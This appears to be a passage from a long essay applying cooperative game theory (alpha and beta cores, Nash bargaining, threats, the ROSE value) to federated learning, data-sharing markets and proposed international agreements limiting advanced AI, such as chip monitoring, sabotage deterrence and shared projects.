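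Separability makes these games much easier to analyse. Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, point out that the action a player likes best for itself never depends on what the others do. Shared random draws make no difference, since a player's expected payoff depends only on how often each of the others takes each action, which suits players who cannot randomise together. To find what a member of a coalition can count on under alpha, we add what the coalition's members give it to the least that each outsider could give it.

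### A bargaining solution that two players reject

In one of Treutlein's examples, three players each have three options. Each cell lists what the option gives to players 1, 2 and 3.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| **Player 2** | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| **Player 3** | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

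Players who care only about their own payoffs all choose option 1, and each gets 3. Treutlein uses this Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, the outcome if the players reach no agreement.

The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, is a natural candidate for the agreement. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) lists the four conditions from which Nash derived it. The outcome must not depend on the scale on which a player measures payoffs. No other agreement may be better for everybody. Removing alternatives that the players would not have chosen must make no difference, and players in identical positions must get the same. Treutlein suggests that agents who cannot communicate might all settle on this solution because it follows from simple conditions.

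Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose option 3 with probability p and option 2 otherwise, while player 3 keeps to option 1. Players 1 and 2 then get 5 − p each, and player 3 gets 3 + 4p. The product of the gains is

(2 − p)² × 4p,

which is largest when p is 2/3. The payoffs are then about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), and no other plan gives a larger product. Player 3 gains the most while doing nothing for the others.

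Players 1 and 2 can block this agreement. If both always choose option 2, they get 5 each, whatever player 3 does. Treutlein notes that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, another well-known answer to the bargaining problem, has the same weakness here.

The agreement (5, 5, 3), in which players 1 and 2 choose option 2 and player 3 chooses option 1, is stable. Players 1 and 2 can produce at most 10 together, so they cannot both get more than 5. Either of them would get at most 3.5 by leaving with player 3. Player 3 can guarantee only 3 alone. The three cannot all gain either. Player 3 would have to give up 3 to raise the other two by 0.5 each, and they could give player 3 only 2 in return for that gain.

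Player 3 gets exactly 3 in every stable agreement, so cooperation can be stable here only if player 3 gains nothing from it. Anything more would have to come from option 3, but players 1 and 2 would then lose more from that option than they gain from player 3, and they would do better on their own.

### When cooperation harms a third player

Player 3 does worse still in another of Treutlein's examples:

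| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| **Player 2** | (0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| **Player 3** | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If everyone chooses option 1, the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). Player 3 happens to benefit when players 1 and 2 each pursue their own aims. But players 1 and 2 also share an aim. If they both choose option 2 to pursue it, they get 8 each, and player 3 gets only the 5 it produces for itself.

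Suppose first that any group that leaves expects the outsiders to keep playing their Nash equilibrium strategies. This is in effect the gamma rule from the pollution treaties. Player 3 then expects 15 from leaving, and players 1 and 2 expect 8 each from leaving together. Treutlein concludes that a stable agreement would have to give the three players (8, 8, 15), which is impossible.

That is slightly more than stability requires, since a pair stays if at least one of its members has nothing to gain. But the core is still empty. One of players 1 and 2 must get at least 8, and the other at least the 5 it could get alone, so together they need at least 13. If both choose option 3, they get a total of 12 and player 3 gets 17. They can switch to option 2 some of the time until player 3 is down to 15, but this raises their total only to about 12.7.

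Under alpha, player 3 has to allow for players 1 and 2 both choosing option 2, so it can guarantee only 5. The agreement (8, 8, 5) is then stable. Players 1 and 2 cannot both get more than 8 under any plan, and neither could get more than 5 by leaving with player 3.

Alpha seems the more realistic assumption here, even though it is more pessimistic. If player 3 leaves, players 1 and 2 have no reason to stop working together, since stopping would reduce their payoffs from 8 to 5. They would choose option 2 even if they had never considered player 3, so their choice isn't a threat.

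The calculation that showed the core to be empty also shows that every agreement in the alpha-core gives player 3 less than 15. Player 3 would therefore be better off if nobody cooperated. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, because there may be no stable agreement that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be in that equilibrium.

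### Why a stable agreement exists

Alpha also includes responses that outsiders would make only to do harm. Treutlein wants to exclude those but keep side effects like the one that hurts player 3. Outsiders may form any groups, but each group must choose a plan that it could not improve for one of its members without making another worse off. The least that player j would give player i under any such plan is j's floor for i. A coalition can then rely on what its members give one another plus the outsiders' floors for those members.

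In the pollution treaty between three countries, payoffs are additively separable because each country's effort benefits every country by a fixed amount per unit. A country that withdraws can count on only 0.5 under alpha. Under Treutlein's rule it can count on 2.5, the same as under the gamma rule, because every outsider makes an effort of at least 1. Any less would be worse for both the outsider and its partners.

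Treutlein proves that the core under this rule is never empty when payoffs are additively separable. The alpha rule allows outsiders more responses, so the alpha-core contains this stricter core and is not empty either.

The proof averages the coalitions' plans, as in Scarf's theorem. Suppose there are three players, and each pair can secure a payoff of xᵢ for each member i. Each player then follows the plan it shares with one partner half the time and the plan it shares with the other partner the rest of the time.

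Player 1 gets at least x₁ from the combined plan. In its pair with player 2, it gets at least x₁ from its own plan, player 2's plan and player 3's floor. In its pair with player 3, it gets at least x₁ from its own plan, player 3's plan and player 2's floor, so the average of the two totals is also at least x₁. In the combined plan, player 2 spends half the time on the plan it made with player 1 and half on the plan it made with player 3. The plan it made with player 3 still gives player 1 at least player 2's floor. Player 3 splits its time in the same way, with the same guarantee for player 1, so player 1 gets at least the average.

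The same reasoning works for the other two players and for any balanced collection, so the core is non-empty by Scarf's 1967 theorem. For the alpha-core alone, Scarf's 1971 theorem would have been enough, because separable payoffs are linear in the players' choice probabilities. Treutlein adds that a stable agreement exists even without threats.

The theorem fails when side payments are allowed. The garbage game is additively separable, because each player's loss is the sum of what all players, itself included, dump in its yard, but its core is empty when there are side payments and three or more players. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that one kind of core based on coalitions' totals is non-empty for some separable games. But they require that selfish choices already produce the highest possible total and that each player have an action that is best for everybody at once, so players in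 such a game have little need for an agreement.

### The beta-core

Alpha and beta can differ even in an additively separable game. One example is the matrix in Aumann (1961) with 1 added to every payoff. The pair hands out one unit and player 3 hands out another. The pair has only two joint strategies, so one member chooses the row and the other has no choice to make. Each unit therefore comes from a single player, as additive separability requires.

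Treutlein's theorem does not extend to beta either. The garbage game in which each player also has a dollar to give away is additively separable, yet it has no stable agreement under beta. Other separable games may have one. Both (5, 5, 3) and (8, 8, 5) remain stable under beta, because the outsiders have a single strategy against each group that might leave that keeps at least one of its members from gaining.

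Agents who can never observe one another seem closer to the alpha case. Treutlein mentions a more general idea, acausal trade, in which agents negotiate by simulating one another, but thinks it is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. A group that could predict the outsiders' strategy this way would be in the beta case, unless the outsiders could also predict the group's strategy.

### Nash's threat point

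Excluding threats from the core does not settle whether they should affect which agreement the players choose. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's bargaining theory to situations in which threats do affect the agreement. Each player first commits to an action it will take if bargaining fails. These actions determine the disagreement point, from which the players calculate the Nash bargaining solution. The threat point is an equilibrium, so neither player could get a better final agreement by committing to a different action.

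Treutlein gives an example in which player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| **Row 2** | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

Without an agreement or threats, the players would choose row 2 and column 2 and get 3 each. The Nash bargaining solution from that starting point is (4, 4).

Now suppose player 2 commits to column 3 if bargaining fails. Player 1's best response is still row 2, so the disagreement point becomes (−3, 2). Carrying out the threat would lower player 2's payoff by only 1 and player 1's by 6. The bargaining solution moves to (2.5, 4.75), which the players reach by choosing (2, 5) three quarters of the time and (4, 4) otherwise. Player 1 gets less than the 3 it would have had if the two had never bargained.

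Both (4, 4) and (2.5, 4.75) are in the alpha-core, since player 1 can guarantee only −3. The alpha-core allows for player 2's threat but does not determine how much player 2 should get for it. Nash's theory does, taking into account how much player 2 would lose by carrying it out.

### Should threats count?

Treutlein doubts that agreements should rest on threats. People often cannot commit to carrying out a threat that would hurt them too. Such an agreement would also be coerced, and it seems reasonable for a rational agent to refuse to give in to coercion. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), moreover, nobody can deliver a threat.

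Kuhn and colleagues, however, include Harsanyi's account of how Nash distinguished cooperative games from non-cooperative ones. In a cooperative game, players can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, because both depend on the ability to commit to a strategy. Treutlein assumes that agents in ECL can commit to a compromise, so a further argument is needed to show that they could not commit to a threat.

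Treutlein also proves that the agreement based on threats is consistent with the kind of reasoning ECL relies on. The players can hold beliefs about how their actions are connected that make following that agreement the best choice for each of them. Treutlein accepts that threats might matter in ECL for the same reason bargaining does: agents may reason about what they would agree to if they could negotiate, and a negotiation can include threats.

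Nash supported the threat point with separate conditions, one of which is that a player can never benefit from losing some of its options. This may be false if the other player can see which options are left. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other, and one car has no steering wheel. The other driver has to swerve. If the first car had a steering wheel, the second driver could insist that the first one swerve.

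A later defence of Nash's solution relies on repetition. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) develop a suggestion of Nash's to give the solution a firmer foundation, then apply similar reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem for such players than in a single encounter. This strengthens the case for using Nash's solution for companies that renew a contract every year, but does little to support using it for ECL, which Treutlein models as a single decision by agents who never learn what the others did.

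Ignoring threats still requires another disagreement point, because whether a demand is extortion or a fair trade depends on what would have happened without it. Treutlein proposes giving each player the most it can produce for itself plus the others' floors. Some stable agreement then always leaves everyone at least as well off as at the disagreement point, but the Nash bargaining solution may not select such an agreement. In the example with the stable agreement (5, 5, 3), the proposed disagreement point is again (3, 3, 3), so the bargaining solution is still (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), and players 1 and 2 still block it.

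Treutlein also recommends looking at the ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"), a newer rule designed to resist threats. Suppose the players can make side payments, and player 2 chooses between A, which gives (9, 1), and B, which gives (0, 4). If player 2 threatens to choose B, Nash's method starts from (0, 4) and divides the remaining 6 equally, so the players get (3, 7). The ROSE value considers each order in which the players could take the initiative, lets the first one pay the other no more than it has to, and averages the results. Here both orders give (6, 4), because player 1 pays 3, which is what player 2 loses by choosing A over B.

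Suppose player 1 now acquires a button that would lower player 2's payoff by 20 if pressed and leave player 1's unchanged. Nash's disagreement point falls to (0, −16), and the agreement moves to (13, −3). The button would do the same harm whether player 2 chose A or B, so player 2 still loses 3 by choosing A, and the ROSE value stays at (6, 4).

The protection against threats is incomplete. Suppose the button harms player 2 only when player 2 chooses B. When player 1 has the initiative, it no longer has to compensate player 2 for choosing A, so it gets 9. When player 2 has the initiative, player 1 still gets 6. The average is (7.5, 2.5), so the threat earns player 1 another 1.5, though a more destructive button would earn it nothing further. The rule also gives no reward to a player who can help another without losing anything, because it only compensates for losses.

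## Leaving in practice: jointly trained models and agreements between states

Companies that train a model together can watch and obstruct one another, as can states that agree to limit AI, unlike agents who never meet. What a group could secure by leaving such an arrangement depends on whether it could build its own AI, who could interfere with that AI, and who would learn first what the others were doing. The work on these arrangements does not use Aumann's two definitions, so reading it in terms of alpha and beta is an interpretation.

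### Training a model without pooling data

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or banks train one model without gathering their raw data in one place. Each participant improves a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends back a new model, and the process repeats. Any group of participants could leave and train their own model this way.

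Participants might want to leave a jointly trained model because other participants' data can make it worse as well as better. Suppose three hospitals each want to estimate the average recovery time of their own patients. Recovery times have a variance of 100 between patients, and the hospitals' true averages have a variance of 1. Pooling data reduces the error from having few patients, but it adds error because the other hospitals' patients are different. The table gives each hospital's expected squared error.

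| Patients per hospital | Alone | Two hospitals together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) prove in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* that no group gains by leaving the full federation if each participant's number of data points is at most the ratio of the two variances, which is 100 here.

Each hospital's error depends only on the data in its own group. Outsiders cannot change that error, so the order of moves does not matter, and the alpha and beta cores are the same.

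*Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines blocking differently. A participant's utility is a constant minus the model's expected error on that participant's data. With n participants in total, a group S of size |S| blocks a model if some other model would give every member at least n/|S| times its present utility, and at least one member more than that. If there are three participants, both members of a pair must gain at least 50%, and one of them more, while a participant alone must more than triple its utility. The group may choose any possible model, even one it could not train with its own data alone.

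Without the factor n/|S|, a stable model might not exist. Suppose three participants want very different models, and every compromise divides a total utility of 1 between them. Each could get 1 from its ideal model, so under the ordinary definition at least one participant would block any given compromise. With the factor, an equal division is stable. A participant leaving alone would have to more than triple its utility of 1/3, but it can get at most 1. A pair would need at least 1/2 each and a total above 1, which no compromise provides. But a model that passes this test may still be unstable in the ordinary sense, for example if two of the three participants could gain 40% each by leaving.

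Chaudhury and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if utilities are continuous and, for any weighted sum of the utilities, the models that maximise it form a convex set. For each model θ, they look for the models d that maximise

u₁(d)/u₁(θ) + … + uₙ(d)/uₙ(θ).

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some θ is among its own maximisers. At that θ every ratio is 1, so the sum is n, and no other model can have a higher sum. No group S can block θ, because its |S| members would each need a ratio of at least n/|S|, with at least one needing more, and their ratios alone would then add up to more than n.

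If the utilities are also concave, the model that maximises their product is stable. This is the Nash bargaining solution with a disagreement point of zero. Chaudhury and colleagues' training method, CoreFed, looks for this model by giving more weight to changes from participants whom the current model serves badly. Chaudhury and colleagues prove that the method finds a stable model for linear and logistic regression. For neural networks, they prove only an approximate result, which compares the trained model with others close to it.

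They tested CoreFed against FedAvg, the standard averaging method. The largest difference came with three participants who trained a neural network to recognise objects in small images:

| Utility | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.25 | 3.25 | 3.46 |
| CoreFed | 1.63 | 3.17 | 3.32 |

Participant 1's utility is more than six times higher with CoreFed than with FedAvg, so participant 1 alone could block FedAvg. The other two participants lose 2% and 4% under CoreFed, and no group gains by switching back to FedAvg. With ten participants, CoreFed raises the lowest utility from 1.15 to 1.42 and the average from 2.52 to 2.55. These experiments compare only two models at a time, so some group might still do much better with a third model.

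### When the participants compete

The accuracy of a group's model may not depend on what outsiders do, but if the group and the outsiders sell to the same customers, the model's value depends on how good the outsiders' models are. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that exchange data and then compete on the accuracy of their predictions. It assumes that if a group leaves, the outsiders respond by sharing all their data with one another.

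This makes every outsider as accurate as possible, which is the worst response for every member of the group, whatever the group does. Alpha and beta therefore still give the same result, although leaving is now worth less. The threat is also easier to believe than a threat to pollute in revenge, because market shares add up to 1 and the outsiders gain whatever the group loses.

Suppose three firms have equal amounts of data, and each firm's accuracy equals the amount of data it receives from the others. If customers all choose the most accurate firm and divide equally between firms that tie, full sharing gives each firm a third of the market. Any two firms would do better by sharing only with each other and taking half each. That agreement is stable because the excluded firm can win customers only by tying for first place, so it cannot offer either of the others more than half the market.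 Tang and colleagues prove that a stable agreement always exists in such a market, provided that accuracy changes continuously with the data a firm receives and more data never reduces it.

If less accurate firms also keep some customers, there may be no stable agreement. Suppose market shares are proportional to accuracy, a firm's own data do not improve its accuracy, and firms 1 and 2 share only with each other. Firm 3 can offer firm 1 all its data for very little in return. By switching to firm 3, firm 1 would get nearly the whole market, and firm 3 would get a little instead of nothing. The assumption about a firm's own data is extreme, but the offer still works if they count as much as data from others. Firm 1's share then rises from 40% to nearly 50%, and firm 3's from 20% to about 25%.

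Tang and colleagues also calculate how far such markets are from stability. In the version where a firm's own data count for nothing, under any agreement among three firms, some group can raise all its members' shares by 50%, or as close to that as it likes. Full sharing limits the gain to 50%, and no agreement can do better. With very many firms, the figure falls to about 21%. Tang and colleagues call an agreement that limits groups' gains in this way a β-core, but their β is the size of the gain and is unrelated to Aumann's beta. Full sharing would count as stable under Chaudhury and colleagues' definition, because to object, a group of s firms would need at least 1/s of the market each and more than the whole market in total, which is impossible.

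Stable agreements exist again if every group has to divide its revenue equally, because firm 3 can no longer win over firm 1 by offering it nearly all the revenue. Allowing the firms to make any payments they like would not help, because any two of the three can take the whole market and no division gives every pair that much.

Competition can make alpha and beta differ only if outsiders must choose which member to hurt. Suppose firms 1 and 2 leave together and sell in different countries. Each earns 1, gains another 1 if the pair tailors its model to that firm's country, and loses 1 if firm 3 enters that country. The pair can tailor the model to only one country, and firm 3 can enter only one. These are the payoffs in Aumann's matrix with 1 added to each, so the pair can secure 1 for each member under beta but not under alpha.

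Firms can also limit what they share so that none loses market share to another. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, design a contract that raises every firm's precision, its chance of selling to a visitor, by the same percentage. The firm with the most data receives everything, and the others receive just enough to match its percentage increase. For example, suppose a firm with N data points has a precision of N/(N + 100), and two firms have 100 and 300 data points. The larger firm receives all 100 of the other's points, which raises its precision from 0.75 to 0.8. The smaller firm receives about 14 points, which raises its precision from 0.5 to 0.533. If they are the only firms in the market, their market shares stay the same and both make 6.7% more profit.

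That comparison is with a market where nobody shares. A group might do better still by sharing only among its members, depending on how strongly customers react to quality. Under the contract, three firms with 100 data points each would share everything and each make a profit of 0.25 (a third of the market times a precision of 0.75). Two firms that left together would each make 0.242 if market shares were proportional to precision, so they would stay, but 0.260 if market shares were proportional to the square of precision, so they would leave.

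In simulations, competition also reduces the benefits of cooperation, though less when the task is hard. Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, model ten organisations that can generate artificial data to improve a shared model. Going from weak to strong competition reduced the total benefit of generating this data by 65% on the easiest of three image-recognition tasks and by 24% on the hardest. Payments to organisations that contributed more offset about a third of the loss from moderate competition. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, found that firms are more likely to collaborate when the market is less competitive or the task is harder.

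Some researchers divide participants into separate groups instead of keeping a single federation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, choose the groups so that nobody helps a competitor or a competitor's supporters. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) also lets each group train its own model, but tests only whether one participant would want to move, not whether several would want to leave together.

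A participant can also stay in a federation and contribute badly. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) studies banks that jointly train a model to detect money laundering. A bank that reports a suspicious customer may face a costly investigation, so it has a reason to understate the risk and rely on the others. The central server may not detect this, because it receives changes to the model and not the data behind them. If competition is intense enough, a voluntary federation can leave everyone worse off than if each bank worked alone. In simulations, banks achieved 54% of the best possible result when working alone, 56% when sharing was compulsory, and 87% when they were paid according to how accurate their reports later proved to be.

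### What a rival AI would cost a state

Among states, leaving usually means developing AI that an agreement forbids. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose one of the strictest agreements. MIRI wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people until someone can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities.

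Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used for training. If a training run used half of that capacity, 16 chips would take about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At the same rate per chip, 2,000 H100s could do that in about seven weeks and would cost about $60 million. That leaves out the buildings, the staff and the experiments before the final training run, but a state or a large company could easily afford it.

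Getting the chips unnoticed would be harder. Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so inspectors and intelligence agencies can trace them. Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that no state has a complete supply chain of its own for the most advanced chips. A breakaway group could start with the chips it already has, but would struggle to replace them if the others cut off supplies.

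The group could start from an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, run and modify. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best models that companies offered to the public. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. So a group that included either country could soon have a competitive AI, while a group with neither would need much longer.

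The value of a slightly weaker AI depends on what states want it for. A model six months behind the best can still do useful work in hospitals and offices, but it may be worth little in a contest that only the leader wins, like the market in which all customers choose the most accurate firm. These estimates will also go out of date quickly, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of operations. The MIRI agreement would restrict research as well as chips for this reason.

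### Deterring defectors or defeating them

Proposals differ in how they expect other states to respond to one that builds anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence. They expect no state to try to dominate the others with AI if it knows that they would sabotage the attempt. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and argue that it already exists by default. They doubt that a treaty without the threat of force would hold, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

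The states threatening sabotage would first learn about the project through spying and then choose how to attack, which is the order of moves in alpha. If they can disable the whole project, the builders can secure nothing under either alpha or beta, as in the game with three principals. The order would matter if two states built an AI together and the others could attack only one state's share of it. The builders would then want to know which share was in danger before deciding how to divide the project.

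The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose begins with sanctions and visa bans, and allows the coalition to disrupt forbidden projects if necessary. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the participating states to wartime allies such as Britain and the Soviet Union, who set aside their rivalry to defeat a common enemy. MIRI thinks deterrence would fail against people who believe that superintelligence would bring them unlimited wealth and power, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence unsafely.

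Both cores assume that a group leaves only if it can secure something better. But a group that can secure nothing may still leave if it thinks sabotage might fail and the gain from success is large enough. If staying is worth 1, success is worth 20 and failure is worth 0, a 10% chance of success makes leaving worth 2 on average. An agreement in the alpha-core can therefore still collapse if a group is willing to take the risk.

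### Checking chips or disabling them

Aarne and Petrie consider how AI chips themselves could help to enforce an agreement. Each chip would contain a second processor that could prove to other states what the chip had been used for and, in some versions, stop it from working. They compare three arrangements:

- **Verification.** States use the chips to prove that they are keeping the agreement. No chip refuses to work. If a state breaks the rules or stops providing proof, the others retaliate in other ways, for example by no longer complying themselves.
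- **Built-in rules.** The chips refuse to carry out forbidden computations. The rules expire after a period such as three months, and new rules need a digital signature from every state in a group of approvers. A chip whose rules have expired stops working.
- **Operating licences.** A chip works only while it has a valid licence, which the authority in charge can refuse to renew.

A simple model compares how stable these arrangements would be. Two states each get 1 while both keep the agreement. If one breaks it, both race to build the most powerful AI. The winner gets W and the loser gets 0, but with probability c the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. If the first to break the agreement wins a race without a catastrophe with probability p, it does better to keep the agreement when

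W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that W, the value of winning, might be 1.5 and c 0.1. States would then keep the agreement as long as p is below about 0.74. This limit depends heavily on W. If W were 2, the limit would fall to about 0.56.

With verification, the other state soon notices a violation and can start racing at once, so p stays close to one half and breaking the agreement is worth about 0.68. With built-in rules, a state might secretly bypass the rules on its own chips while the other state's chips still obeyed them. If this raised p to 0.8, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.08. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification would probably be more stable, even though it doesn't directly prevent violations, as long as the agreement still deals with the dangers that led to it. But an agreement based on verification could collapse suddenly, because every state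 would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips.

The model has only two states, so alpha and beta give the same result. It also doesn't cover states leaving together. If a third state joined the agreement, a state that left alone might win half the time, while two that left together might win 80% of the time and value a shared victory at 1.4 each. With the same risk of catastrophe, leaving alone is worth 0.68 and leaving together is worth 1.01. The agreement would therefore deter any one state from leaving alone, but it would not deter two from leaving together.

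The kind of enforcement can also affect whether alpha or beta fits. Built-in rules correspond to beta because a breakaway group can plan around them, as it can with a mediator's published rule. An authority that issues licences fits alpha, since it can wait to see what the group builds and then switch off the chips of whichever member depends on them most.

The power to disable chips could also help those who leave. If one approver found a way around the rules on its own chips and then refused to sign new ones, everyone else's chips would stop working when the old rules expired. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. If a single approver could extend them, it could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep some of its chips on the old ones.

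Licences could be safer from abuse if a signature from any one of several major states were enough to keep a chip running. A chip would then stop working only if all of those states refused to sign. But this would also protect any breakaway group that included one of them. To disable such a group's chips, the others would need the power to act without that state's consent, and every state would then have reason to fear that power being used against it.

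### A single international project

States could also put all work on the most advanced AI into one shared project. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could verify that nobody was developing such AI outside it, but they consider this a lot to ask politically at present.

Intelsat, an international organisation set up to run communications satellites, shows how a treaty can deal with members that want their own systems. Its 1971 agreement allowed separate satellites, but a member that wanted to use them for international public communications first had to consult the others, to ensure the systems were technically compatible and to avoid significant economic harm to Intelsat. The members' assembly could respond only with recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt.

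Intelsat's members could therefore build their own satellite systems. The other members often learned of these plans first, but the treaty gave them no power to interfere. In the game with three principals, this is the case where principal 3 can do nothing to the rival and can keep no more than 1 of the 3. To keep its members, a shared AI project with the same terms would have to give each group of them at least as much as it could get from its own system. The national security exemption would leave a larger gap than it did for satellites, since states might claim that almost any powerful AI was for their defence.

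### Escalation and error

Relying on interference is dangerous if states misunderstand one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on a ladder of escalation, from spying up to open hostilities, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is also a poor warning. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, which helps hide an attack. A state that does not realise it has been attacked has no reason to stop, and a state whose training run fails by accident may blame a rival.

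States could also attack the wrong target. From outside, a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that answers customers' questions. Under MAIM, any rival that feels threatened might attack, so the risk of a mistake grows with the number of rivals. If five rivals each had a 5% chance of attacking by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 23%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to reduce this risk, perhaps by AI systems that could examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules. They also suggest off-switches controlled jointly by states.

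*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival. Building a data centre underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which would give the rival years to attack.

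Disabling chips remotely would be less violent, and states could reverse a mistake by issuing a new licence. But one design flaw might affect a very large number of chips at once. The first state to find such a flaw could free its own chips while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. Aarne and Petrie warn that this possibility might lead major states to reject built-in rules altogether.
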